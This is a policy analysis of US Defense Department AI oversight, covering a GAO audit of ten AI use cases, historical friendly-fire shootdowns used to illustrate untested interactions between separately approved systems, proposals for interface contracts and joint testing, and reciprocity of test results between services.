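GAO published its audit (GAO-27-107837) on October 14, 2026. A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defense authorization bill had called for it. GAO surveyed ten components about one selected use of AI each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five services, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, software that carries out multistep tasks by itself. The components answered between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and GAO's case summaries include information up to March 2026.

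The fullest news account of the answers is EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Applying the governance tenet to the selected case | All 10 had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had established them or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
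| Requirements that match the responsible AI tenets | 4 said the selected case had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | 7 said it would happen; 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |

GAO warned that the results do not generalize to the whole department. It did not choose the ten cases at random, and they make up less than 3 percent of the 378 AI projects that the department had counted by February 2026. CDAO officials thought the true total was probably higher. Even if the sample had been random, four out of ten would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 17 to 69 percent of the department's AI projects.

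The totals also do not show how the gaps overlap. As many as six of the ten projects had none of these gaps if the same four lacked both matching requirements and identified risks, and those four included the three that were unsure about monitoring. If the gaps were spread as widely as possible, every project had at least one.

The answer about requirements does not mean that four systems had no requirements, or bad ones. An Army requirement that a drone find 85 percent of armored vehicles plainly serves the principle of reliability, but an official comparing it with tenets about governance and the workforce might reasonably report no match. Some of the four systems may have been well specified in documents that used different terms.

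The three "don't know" answers about monitoring are harder to excuse, because an official who had considered monitoring and judged it unnecessary could have answered "no". "Don't know" suggests that nobody had decided, or that the respondent was too far from the project to know. Either would be a problem for a learned model, whose accuracy can drift after fielding.

Components also seem to have found it easier to create oversight bodies than to organize their work. Nine had at least begun to write such bodies into guidance, but only seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

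### The council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. The toolkit only partly explains the gap, because it was publicly launched in December 2024, near the start of the gap, though the office may have kept revising it. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter that sets its members' roles and responsibilities or how often they meet, and GAO concluded that it "is at risk of lapsing again."

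According to Bot Mutiny, officials from four components said they ran into problems during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration." The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and struggled to obtain other components' practices. In complaints unrelated to the council, a Marine Corps respondent wrote that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent wrote that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

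The CDAO was also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but Oliverio also reported that only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while the office restructured after its 2025 move.

By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished, so the department had completed just under 55 percent. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this with the department's own goals of 56 percent by the end of fiscal 2024, 76 percent by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84 percent by the end of fiscal 2026. A year and a half after the 2024 deadline, the department was still one task short of that year's goal. To reach the 2026 goal, it would have had to finish 19 more tasks in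 about five months.

Even completing the plan would not have shown whether practice was consistent across projects. GAO found that the CDAO counted finished tasks but had no metrics for the implementation of responsible AI itself. An office can publish a guide and mark the task complete without knowing whether anyone has read it.

GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the division's workforce needs. Neither recommendation would make the toolkit compulsory. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The department agreed to both new recommendations by email. In late October, EconoTimes reported that GAO listed both as open, with no completion date.

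### Voluntary rules, a weak center or different needs

The toolkit had been public for 19 months when the survey began, yet four respondents had no requirements that matched the tenets and four had not identified operational risks. Supporters of central assurance can read these gaps as proof that components neglect whatever is optional. Neglect alone would not easily explain why all ten had done something about governance, or why the Air Force had sought out other components' practices. The survey is also weak evidence about the toolkit itself, because the reported answers do not show which of the ten projects had used it. A project that ignored the toolkit would look the same as one that used it to no effect.

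GAO's recommendations fit the view that the center was too weak. Components wanted help, but the body meant to provide it did not meet for most of a year. The Marine Corps' complaint also supports this view, because putting tools on classified networks is a job for a central office with enough engineers. More staff would help less with the Air Force's trouble with proprietary models, which depends mostly on what contracts require companies to disclose. The staffing figure also dates from six months after the survey closed, so it does not show how short-staffed the division was when the components responded.

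A third explanation, offered by defenders of the services, is that different uses need different safeguards. A program that sorts spare-parts records may have no operational risks worth listing, and monitoring it like a target recognizer would be wasteful. This surely explains some of the variation, but only where someone judged which safeguards a program needed. It does not explain the answers of the three respondents who did not know about monitoring.

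The CDAO moved under the research and engineering chief on the day the survey closed, and the January 2026 strategy came later, so these events can hardly explain what the components wrote.

The survey cannot distinguish between the other explanations. All ten components worked under voluntary guidance and gave almost all their answers while the council was dormant, so the survey has no comparison group with compulsory rules or an active council. Because each component reported on a single use, differences between components may also reflect differences between uses. If the Army's project had monitoring and the Navy's did not, the Army might be more careful or might have picked a riskier system.

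GAO could fix the last problem with a modest extension of the survey, asking each of the five services about the same three kinds of AI, for example target recognition, maintenance forecasting and document drafting, for 15 cases in all. If every service monitored its target recognizers and none monitored its drafting software, the variation would mostly reflect how the AI is used. If one service monitored all three kinds and another monitored none, the variation would mostly reflect differences between the services.

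Finding out whether voluntary rules or weak central support causes inconsistent practice requires changing one and leaving the other alone. The department has in effect agreed to do this. If it fills the seven vacant posts and charters the council while the toolkit stays voluntary, GAO could repeat its survey a year later. A clear improvement would suggest that the components mainly lacked support, and little change would strengthen the case for compulsory rules. GAO would have to word the new survey carefully, because since January 2026 its respondents may no longer mean the same thing by "responsible AI."

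## Whether systems approved separately are safe together

Even if every service tested its AI carefully and by the same methods, most approvals would still cover one system at a time. Each approval depends on assumptions about the other systems nearby, and often nobody is responsible for checking those assumptions.

Suppose the Air Force protects a base with a counter-drone system. Its software treats a small aircraft as hostile if it flies toward the base and does not answer a radio request for identification. An operator then has ten seconds to stop the shot. Air Force testers fly friendly drones past the base 300 times, and the system never fires at one. The drones identify themselves on every flight because the testers assume that friendly drones always do.

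The Army, meanwhile, has approved its target-recognition drone to go silent when it detects jamming. This makes sense because an enemy who can jam can usually also listen, and could locate the drone if it kept transmitting. The silent drone flies home along a stored route. It succeeds in all 60 of the Army's jamming trials, none of which takes place near an Air Force base.

When jamming starts in a real operation, the drone goes silent, its route home crosses the approach to the base, and the Air Force system shoots it down. Both systems have done what their testers approved. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases a method of hazard analysis on cases like this, in which the parts of a system interact unsafely although none has failed.

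Multiplying the two services' failure rates would have understated the danger. Suppose the drone's transmitter fails on one flight in 100, and the operator misses one wrong classification in 20. The estimated risk to a drone passing the base is then 1 in 2,000. Under jamming, however, every drone is silent. The same jamming may also block the operator's calls to the Army, so suppose the operator misses half of the wrong classifications. The risk is then 1 in 2, a thousand times the estimate, because the jamming weakens both safeguards.

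In a similar accident in late February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone on the Mexican border near Fort Hancock, Texas. Funk and Toropin (2026) reported that the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate, citing "interagency coordination" among other concerns, according to Reuters (2026). The early reports do not explain why the crew took the drone for a threat, so it is too soon to blame a mismatch between systems. But the weapon is now in regular use, and CBS News reported in September that it had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks.

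### Counting the combinations

Suppose three services each bring four types of system to an operation. The 12 types form 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2), of which 18 are within a service (6 in each) and 48 are between services. If every service tested all of its own pairs, 73 percent of the pairs would still be untested.

The 18 internal pairs are not automatically safe either, because a ship and an aircraft from the same strike group can be nearly as unfamiliar with each other as two services. In December 2024 the Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times (2025) reported that the Navy's investigators blamed a series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy's summary, which SeaWaves reprinted, also cites a lack of integrated training opportunities.

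Counting pairs understates the problem, because some failures occur only when three systems interact. Suppose the jamming that silenced the Army's drone came from a Navy aircraft. When testers fly the drone past the Air Force base without the Navy aircraft, the drone transmits and nothing happens. When they fly it with the Navy aircraft away from the base, it goes silent but gets home. When they switch on the Navy jammer near the base without the drone, the counter-drone radar may keep working normally. Each pair would then pass its test, even though the drone is destroyed when all three systems operate together. Twelve types form 220 groups of three, only 12 of which lie within one service, and 4,083 groups of two or more.

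Each time a system's software is updated, it has to be checked again with every other type. If each of the 12 types is updated once a month, and each update requires checks with the 11 others, that makes 132 pair checks a month. The number of copies also matters, because drones that reliably avoid each other in pairs may still force each other into the ground in a group of 200.

Most combinations don't need testing. An undersea mine hunter and a drone that looks for tanks may never share data, space, radio frequencies or a target. Testers can begin with the missions that commanders plan and list which systems interact in each. If 40 of the 66 pairs share nothing, 26 remain. Testers can then compare the written assumptions for those 26 and start testing with pairs where one system depends on something the other isn't guaranteed to do, especially if a mistake could kill someone.

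After choosing a group of systems to test together, testers still have to pick the conditions. Ten on-off conditions, such as jamming, darkness or a lost voice link, produce 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing can cover every pair of settings in six runs, and every set of three in about a dozen. The shootdown in the example requires three conditions: jamming, a route home across the base, and an operator who cannot reach the Army. About a dozen runs would include that combination at least once. If the operator catches the mistake half the time, one run may not reveal the problem, so testers should repeat the most dangerous combinations.

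### Four ways a seam can fail

The silent drone is a case of **mismatched assumptions**. Such mismatches are hard to find because each service's assumption is usually true in its own trials. The Air Force had no reason to doubt that friendly drones transmit, since all of its own did.

In other cases the systems can exchange data, but **the data mean different things** on each side. Suppose an Army drone and an Air Force sensor both report a tank with 80 percent confidence. Navy command software that treats the two reports as independent, and starts from even odds, will calculate a 94 percent chance that the object is a tank (0.64 ÷ 0.68). But suppose the Air Force has never checked its scores against results, and its "80 percent" labels are right only 55 percent of the time. The correct answer is then 83 percent. If the Air Force sensor is only repeating the Army's report, the correct answer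 is 80 percent, because the second report adds no information. The Navy operator would see 94 percent in all three cases.

**The services may update their systems at different times.** The Army might add an "unconfirmed" marker to its drone's messages in March, while the Navy installs software that can read it in June. For three months, Navy operators would see unconfirmed labels as ordinary ones. Even an improvement to one system can cause problems in another. If the Army retrains its drone to report vehicles that are farther away, the Navy software may receive more reports than it can sort.

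The last kind is **unclear responsibility**. An Air Force operator who sees an unidentified drone may expect the Army to call if the drone is the Army's, while the Army expects the Air Force to ask. Neither service has broken a rule. Responsibility can also be unclear before fielding. The parts of the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture had testers, but no agency led operational testing of the whole.

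### The Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994

On April 14, 1994, two Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives through a no-fly zone the fighters were patrolling. An Air Force AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks and directs other aircraft, was supposed to keep everyone informed. For *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), GAO reviewed the official investigation and interviewed more than 160 people.

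The AWACS crew knew the helicopters were in the zone, but the fighter pilots did not. The daily flight order listed the helicopters "as required," without times, because their schedules were uncertain. The fighter pilots twice reported an unknown contact, and nobody on the AWACS told them about the friendly helicopters. The helicopter crews could not hear these exchanges because they were on another radio frequency. Each fighter pilot then made one pass, looked for a few seconds and mistook the Black Hawks, which carried extra fuel tanks on their sides, for Iraqi Hind helicopters.

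The crews could not talk by radio because two services' arrangements, each sensible on its own, did not match. Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the fighters had new anti-jamming radios and the helicopters did not. The helicopters therefore stayed on the frequency for aircraft traveling to the zone, which the task force commander understood to be a safety measure. The fighters' orders were to turn off the anti-jamming mode to talk to several types of aircraft with older radios, but the list left out the Black Hawk helicopters, so the crews could not have spoken to each other even on the same frequency. By one account, helicopter pilots had complained six months earlier that fighters kept locking their radars onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters.

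A similar mistake kept the flight plans from reaching the F-15 pilots. The head of one F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedule, because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The task force commander flew with that squadron and assumed that every squadron received the schedule.

The role of the electronic identification system is less certain. The helicopters were transmitting a code meant for use outside the zone, as their pilots routinely did, and the president of the accident board concluded that this kept the fighters from getting a reply in one identification mode. GAO rejected that conclusion. An Air Force analysis found that, at settings the lead pilot testified to using, the fighter should have displayed a reply regardless of the code. Nobody has established why it did not, or why the separate encrypted mode also failed to give a steady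 reply.

The pilots also broke discipline by not reporting the unknown aircraft to the command officer aboard the AWACS, who could have stopped the attack. Officials told GAO that F-15 pilots had a discipline problem at the time. The task force commander thought that rivalry with F-16 pilots, who were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later, had encouraged the F-15 pilots to hurry.

Before the shootdown, the operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident. That record was weak evidence about the safety of this flight because, according to Leveson and colleagues, the helicopters usually stayed near the edge of the zone but went deep into it that day. Some fixes were simple. Commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily order within 24 hours, and the helicopters later got radios that could reach the fighters.

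### The Patriot missiles in 2003

The Army's Patriot air defense system shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. The crew of another American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, nonetheless judged the Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success" because it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending.

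The Tornado shootdown on March 22 is the better documented of the two, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Such missiles home in on radar signals. Engineers had programmed the classification criteria to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were broad enough to include a jet on its way to land. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

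The other safeguard, identification, failed in two ways. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power, that did not show in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that might have helped. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and saw less of the surrounding air traffic. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but they had learned in training to fire early and trust the system.

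Training had also narrowed what the crews looked for. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied."

Such an accident is hard to rule out by testing because it happens on so few flights. The Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot engagements, which matches two aircraft in 11 engagements. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down only one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20,000, testers would need roughly 60,000 friendly flights without an error. No test range could provide that many, but testers could have looked for the dangerous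 case by flying ordinary landing routes past a Patriot radar with the identification system switched off.

The Defense Science Board found weak links between the Patriot, the AWACS and the Navy's Aegis air defense ships. The links and architecture these systems needed to routinely share and match their tracks were "simply not there," although people assumed they were already doing so. The encrypted identification mode had also performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and money to fix it.

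### Assurance failures and human failures

Failures of assurance were only part of what went wrong in these shootdowns. An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 mistakes in the 1994 shootdown, and an earlier CNAS study of the Patriot attributed the 2003 shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. The table sorts the main findings by whether testing the systems together would probably have exposed them.

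| Finding | Year | Would a combined test have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters and helicopters could not talk by radio | 1994 | Yes, at the first attempted call |
| The fighters' flight order had no helicopter times | 1994 | Probably, if the test used real orders |
| AWACS crew did not warn the fighters | 1994 | Partly; unclear duties would show up, a lapse on the day might not |
| Pilots made one quick pass and did not report the contact | 1994 | No; this was a matter of training and discipline |
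| Missile criteria could match a landing jet | 2003 | Yes, if a silent aircraft flew a normal landing route |
| Identification fault did not show in the cockpit | 2003 | Perhaps, but a bench test of the aircraft would be cheaper |
| Battery lacked codes and communications equipment | 2003 | No; it needed a check in Kuwait before operating |
| Crew had learned to fire early and trust the computer | 2003 | Partly; a test with typical crews and many friendly aircraft could show the danger |

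Much of this applies to AI. A learned model may have to classify far more friendly objects than hostile ones, so even a tiny error rate can make a large share of attacks mistaken. Operators can trust the model too much, and its designers can train it for every threat in the world when a particular war requires something narrower.

Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and identify the ones that were too broad. A learned classifier has no such list, so investigators might know that it mistook a jet for a missile but not which feature caused the error. The fighter pilots could also have flown a second pass, and the wingman later said that they should have. An autonomous aircraft will do so only if it is designed to.

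AI also has some advantages over human crews. Rivalry with F-16 pilots would not affect its decisions, and engineers can replay its recorded inputs thousands of times. The Air Force did not finish retraining and recertifying all of its AWACS crews until October 1994, while a corrected model could reach a whole fleet much sooner. But such a fast update could create a new mismatch if the systems that work with the model stay the same.

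### Two drones that disagree

CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), by Josh Wallin, opens with a fictional scenario, set in 2035, in which two machines classify the same target differently and no person is present to settle the conflict. A surveillance drone spots what seems to be an enemy tank among trees. A commander sends two loitering munitions (drones that search for a target and crash into it) made by different manufacturers. One classifies the target as an enemy tank, and the other classifies it with equal confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming has cut both off from their operators, and their batteries are running low.

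Even if a better data link let the munitions exchange their labels perfectly, they would still have no rule for what to do next. CNAS therefore distinguishes technical standards for interfaces, which cover how machines communicate, from behavioral standards, which would cover how they act around each other. Human crews learn this coordination in training and from written tactics, but CNAS (2025) argues that autonomous systems will need it programmed in advance, even when they come from different vendors.

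An obvious behavioral standard is that neither munition attacks if they disagree. Suppose each one correctly recognizes an enemy tank 90 percent of the time and mistakes a friendly carrier for an enemy 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly call the carrier an enemy only 0.25 percent of the time. If either could attack on its own judgment, the carrier would be in danger 9.75 percent of the time. The drawback of the rule is that the munitions will agree on a real tank only 81 percent of the time, and an enemy who can fool one of them can protect the tank from both. If both models learned from the same images and make the same mistakes, the rule doesn't reduce the risk to the carrier, which stays at 5 percent.

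The services could reasonably choose different rules, but the rules have to be compatible. If one munition follows the cautious rule and the other follows the surveillance drone's original label, the second munition will attack whatever the first reports.

CNAS recommends that the services give leaders responsibility for compatibility between programs, that the Pentagon explore behavioral standards, that testing authorities coordinate their policies, and that testers use common simulations alongside live trials. It supports these proposals with case studies and a scale for classifying how well systems work together. The opening scenario shows that a conflict is possible but not how often one would happen. That frequency matters more to the argument for spending a lot of money on behavioral standards than to the argument for having them.

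Shared definitions would be a start. Industry executives, who acknowledged a commercial interest, complained in War on the Rocks that vendors apply "autonomous" to anything from advanced autopilots to fully independent systems. Two companies could both promise an autonomous drone and mean quite different behavior.

### What interoperability certification covers

The Joint Interoperability Test Command, the Pentagon's joint certifier, tests systems against their "net-ready" requirements. These requirements have traditionally covered whether a system supports the military task, whether it can join the network and be managed there, and whether its information exchanges work. Testers check that the right messages arrive, complete and on time, and that the receiving system can use them.

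This would catch some of the failures in the earlier examples. If the requirements for the Army's drone include sending an "unconfirmed" marker to the Navy, a tester should notice that the Navy software drops it. But the test may leave out that exchange if nobody wrote it into the requirements.

The silent drone is a harder case for certification because the danger arises when the drone and the counter-drone system exchange nothing, so there is no message to check. This could happen even if each system had a valid certificate for every exchange it was designed to make. A certificate for correct messages also does not establish that a confidence score is accurate, that two munitions follow compatible rules, or that a retrained model still behaves as it did in the test.

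### Integration tests, interface contracts and exercises

The most direct remedy is a central integration test. A joint body brings the drone, the jammer and the counter-drone system to one range, with their real operators, and tests them together under the conditions most likely to cause failures. This can reveal failures that nobody predicted, including those that occur only when three systems interact, but it is slow and expensive. If each of the 26 pairs that interact needed a week on the range, the first round would take half a year, during which monthly updates would have changed every system about six times. The test makes most sense for a few dangerous combinations of systems, with simulation covering more cases between tests.

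An interface contract is a written statement of what each system assumes about others and what it guarantees to them. The term comes from software engineering and has nothing to do with purchasing. For the example it might look like this:

- The counter-drone system assumes that every friendly drone within 10 kilometers transmits identification.
- The Army's drone guarantees that it transmits identification, except when it detects jamming.

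Comparing these lines shows that the guarantee does not satisfy the assumption. The 48 pairs that cross service boundaries would need 96 such comparisons, one in each direction per pair. Software could do some of them whenever a system changes. Unlike a message format, a contract can also cover behavior.

Contracts fail when nobody thinks to write an assumption down, or when a guarantee is false. The Tornado's crew believed their identification system was working. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of failure and a test exchange with a control authority after takeoff. An AI contract needs similar checks on its guarantees, such as comparing confidence scores with results after each retraining.

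Proposals differ somewhat on how much to settle in advance. National Defense University (2025) called for service-wide standards for safety and interoperability, and for open designs that let companies replace individual parts. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute doubts that the Pentagon can predict every combination of systems it will need, and favors tools that translate between systems on demand. These tools are useful when a commander combines systems at short notice, but they can only convert information that exists. They can rename the Army's "unconfirmed" marker for the Navy, but they cannot determine whether a soldier checked a label if the Army never recorded that.

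Joint exercises involve people, so they can reveal problems that contracts and simulations are likely to miss, such as an operator waiting for a call that never comes. But they are infrequent. A speaker in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* said that exercises run on a 12- to 18-month timeline, and contrasted them with the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a Pentagon series on sharing data and making joint decisions, which then ran every 90 days. A model updated monthly would change about three times between those experiments and at least 12 times between exercises. An exercise designed to train troops may also avoid the difficult conditions that testers want, because having a drone shot down on the first morning would disrupt the rest of the week's training.

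For most combinations, contracts are the sensible first step because they take little enough work to cover every pair and to repeat after every update. The services can then focus integration tests on mismatches and on groups of systems where an error would kill people, and use exercises to look for what the written assumptions left out. They could do much of this through common methods while keeping their own testing.

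Common methods would not settle which service has to change. The Army could send silent drones home through a fixed corridor where the Air Force holds its fire, like the safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended for aircraft, but an enemy drone might follow them in. The Air Force could require its operator to confirm every shot at a silent drone, but it might then react too late to a real attack. Each service would prefer that the other make the change. A joint commander can order the corridor for one operation, but changing the software for all later operations requires agreement between the services or an order from an official with authority over both.

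## Whether one service can rely on another's test results

The services could free up some range time for testing systems together by not repeating one another's tests of single systems. The Army has already tested its target-recognition drone. If the Marine Corps decides to buy the same drone, it can repeat the trials or use the Army's results. Officials call it reciprocity when one organization accepts another's test evidence or approval without redoing the work.

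Reciprocity can save a lot of test time. If the Army's trials took six weeks and the four other services each repeated them, the five would spend 30 weeks on the range, 24 of them on repeats. Reciprocity would also free some of the few testers who understand learned models, and marines would get the drone sooner.

The Marine Corps could accept the Army's test results and still make its own approval decision, or it could adopt the Army's decision too. Adopting the decision is riskier. The Army tolerates a drone that mistakes some tractors for tanks because a soldier confirms every label after sunset. A Marine unit that relies on the Army's approval without requiring that check takes a risk that no official has accepted.

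### One detector in two kinds of traffic

A detector might find 90 percent of targets and wrongly flag 2 percent of other objects. If the Army tests it on 1,000 objects, 100 of which are targets, it finds 90 of the targets and wrongly flags 18 of the other 900 objects. About 83 percent of its alarms (90 of 108) are then correct.

The Marine Corps then flies the detector along a busy coast road, where only one object in 200 is a target. Among 2,000 objects, it finds 9 of the 10 targets but also flags about 40 of the other 1,990 objects. Only 9 of its 49 alarms are right, or about 18 percent. An operator who learned to trust the alarms on the Army's range would be misled by about four out of five of them on the coast road. If operators there learned to ignore the alarms, they would miss the real targets.

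The Marine Corps could have predicted this without flying at all. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, the share of alarms that are right is

0.9*p* ÷ (0.9*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)).

That share falls to one half when about one object in 46 is a target. The Army's figure of 83 percent does not apply on the coast, but the two rates behind it might, and the Marine Corps can estimate *p* from patrol reports. By the same formula, for 83 percent of its alarms to be correct on the coast road, the detector could flag only about 0.09 percent of harmless objects. To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets that limit, testers would need to present it with roughly 3,300 harmless objects and get no false alarms.

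The two rates carry over only if the objects look alike in both places. If the coast road is full of trucks with cranes, which resemble missile launchers from above, the detector may flag far more than 2 percent of them. A service can recalculate the results for a different number of trucks, but it can't correct this way for trucks that look different from the ones tested.

### What 300 clean trials are worth to another service

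If the drone completes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time, but only in the conditions that the Army sampled. A buyer in another service could easily mistake this result for proof that the drone is that reliable anywhere.

Suppose all 300 flights took place over dry land, but marines will make one flight in five over surf, with glare and spray on the lens. The Army's evidence puts no limit on the failure rate over surf. In the worst case, which nobody expects, the drone fails on every flight there, and its overall failure rate is almost 21 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100).

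The Marine Corps can fix this by flying 60 trials over surf, where the Army has no results, instead of repeating all 300. Sixty clean flights would put the failure rate over surf below about 5 percent and the overall rate below about 1.8 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5). Confidence in the overall limit drops to about 90 percent because it depends on both the 1 percent and 5 percent limits holding.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a civilian agency, had the same difficulty with a model that looked for damaged buildings in aerial images. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), FEMA officials found that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions absent from its training images. They advised the vendor on improving the model but kept no record of the advice. FEMA then extended its use of the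 vendor for another year, so colleagues handling a flood elsewhere might have relied on the model without the warning. The officials had not measured the loss of accuracy they expected, but the next user would still have wanted to know about the prediction. FEMA has since retired the system.

### What the first service has to hand over

The Marine Corps can learn almost nothing useful from a statement that the drone "passed Army testing." It needs six things to decide which results it can use and which trials it must add.

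| Item | For the Army's drone | What the Marine Corps can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Identifiers for the trained model, the compressed copy on the drone's chip, the camera and the surrounding software | Confirm that it is buying what the Army tested |
| Data description | Sources of the training and test images, who labeled them, and whether an armored ambulance counts as an armored vehicle | See whether the data include the objects its own units will meet |
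| Operating conditions | Terrain, season, light, height, jamming, crew training and the share of objects that were targets | Find the conditions that the Army never sampled |
| Raw results | Every image, label, confidence score and operator decision, including those from aborted runs | Apply its own definition of a hit and check that the trials were independent |
| Known failures | Tractors at dusk, and the rule that a soldier confirms labels after sunset | Decide whether its crews can follow the same rule |
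| Triggers for retesting | A retrained model, a new chip or camera, a new region, or a rise in unfamiliar images | Know when the Army's evidence no longer applies |

Raw results are the most useful item and the hardest to share. They may be classified, and every extra copy of the withheld test images makes it more likely that one reaches the contractor. The Army could instead keep the images and run the Marine Corps' scoring software itself. Known failures are also hard to share, because a program office that wants other services to buy its drone has little incentive to disclose the failures involving tractors.

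Contracts can also prevent agencies from sharing results. FEMA officials told GAO that they could not share the damage model's outputs with other federal and state partners because the agency had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. If an Army contracting officer makes the same mistake, the Army may be unable to share the drone's test results when the Marine Corps asks for them years later.

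The package also has to cover the current version of the model. If the contractor retrains the drone every month and the Army takes two months to release its results, the Marine Corps will always hold evidence about a version that the Army no longer flies.

### Ten years of reciprocity in cybersecurity

The Pentagon has tried reciprocity at scale in cybersecurity. A military information system needs an authorization to operate. A senior official, called the authorizing official, signs it after reviewing the security tests and takes responsibility for the remaining risks. Since 2014, components have followed the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process that includes sorting systems by the harm a breach could do, choosing and testing protections, and then monitoring the system in use.

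Components can reuse work in two ways. An official can accept tests that another component ran on the same system, or a system can inherit protections it shares with others, known as common controls. For example, the owner of a data center documents its guards, locks and monitored network once, and nobody has to test the locks again for each new system inside.

In October 2016, a Department of Defense memo made reciprocity "the default" for systems already deployed. Before testing a system, a component had to check whether another had already tested it, and each component had to share its own authorization documents. From December 2017, the department's main database for these documents automatically marked each newly registered system as open to reuse. Components could remove the mark only if the system was classified or about to be retired.

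The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Use of Cybersecurity Reciprocity* (2021) examined four components. Transportation Command and the Defense Health Agency had the arrangements for reuse in place, but the Defense Logistics Agency and the Defense Human Resources Activity did not.

The Defense Logistics Agency had cleared the mark on all its systems, though none that the auditors checked qualified for an exemption. Its officials said the systems had unique missions and mattered only to the agency's own staff, but the auditors rejected this explanation. The agency had also not formally approved its common controls, because it did not treat the policy as a priority. The Human Resources Activity was reorganizing, and its director had not yet given anyone the job. Both agencies corrected most of these problems during the audit.

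Results also varied within the services. Air Force auditors found that their service had cut redundant testing by using five packages of common controls. Army auditors made six recommendations to their service, and Navy auditors made five to theirs. The department's chief information officer (CIO) issued guidance and held meetings but did not check whether components were sharing. DoD OIG found that seven components had approved systems that they had not made available for reuse.

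These findings don't show how often components repeated each other's work. The auditors checked whether a component shared its documents, appointed people to search for other components' documents, and approved its common controls. A component could do all three and still retest everything. The estimated savings are also redacted in the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how much the lapses cost.

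The personal incentives of the officials who sign probably matter too, though the auditors did not examine them. If an intruder gets in through a flaw that another component's testers missed, the official who accepted their work still has to explain why, while the money saved by skipping a second test goes to someone else's budget. Some distrust is also reasonable. In an April 2025 advisory, DoD OIG recommended that the CIO make sure components accurately report which of their systems have authorization.

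Test results are easier to share between services in cybersecurity than in AI. A scan that finds a flawed code library in an Army system would find the same flaw in a Marine Corps copy, whereas the accuracy of a drone's detector can change when the drone crosses a coastline. Location still matters somewhat in security, since a flaw that is harmless on an isolated network can be serious on a connected one. The most useful idea to borrow from cybersecurity is probably the common control, a safeguard that several systems can inherit without each having to reassess it. The Army could supply evidence about the detection model's version, training data and speed on the chip, and the Marine Corps could test only what depends on where and how marines fly the drone.

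### Stronger orders from 2024 to 2026

The deputy secretary tried again in May 2024 with the Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), a one-page memo that told components to reuse tests "except when the cybersecurity risk is too great." If two authorizing officials could not agree, and their components' CIOs could not settle the matter, both had to take it to the department's CIO, who reported these requests to the deputy secretary every month. This gave components a way to escalate disputes with a reluctant partner, which the 2016 memo apparently had not done well enough.

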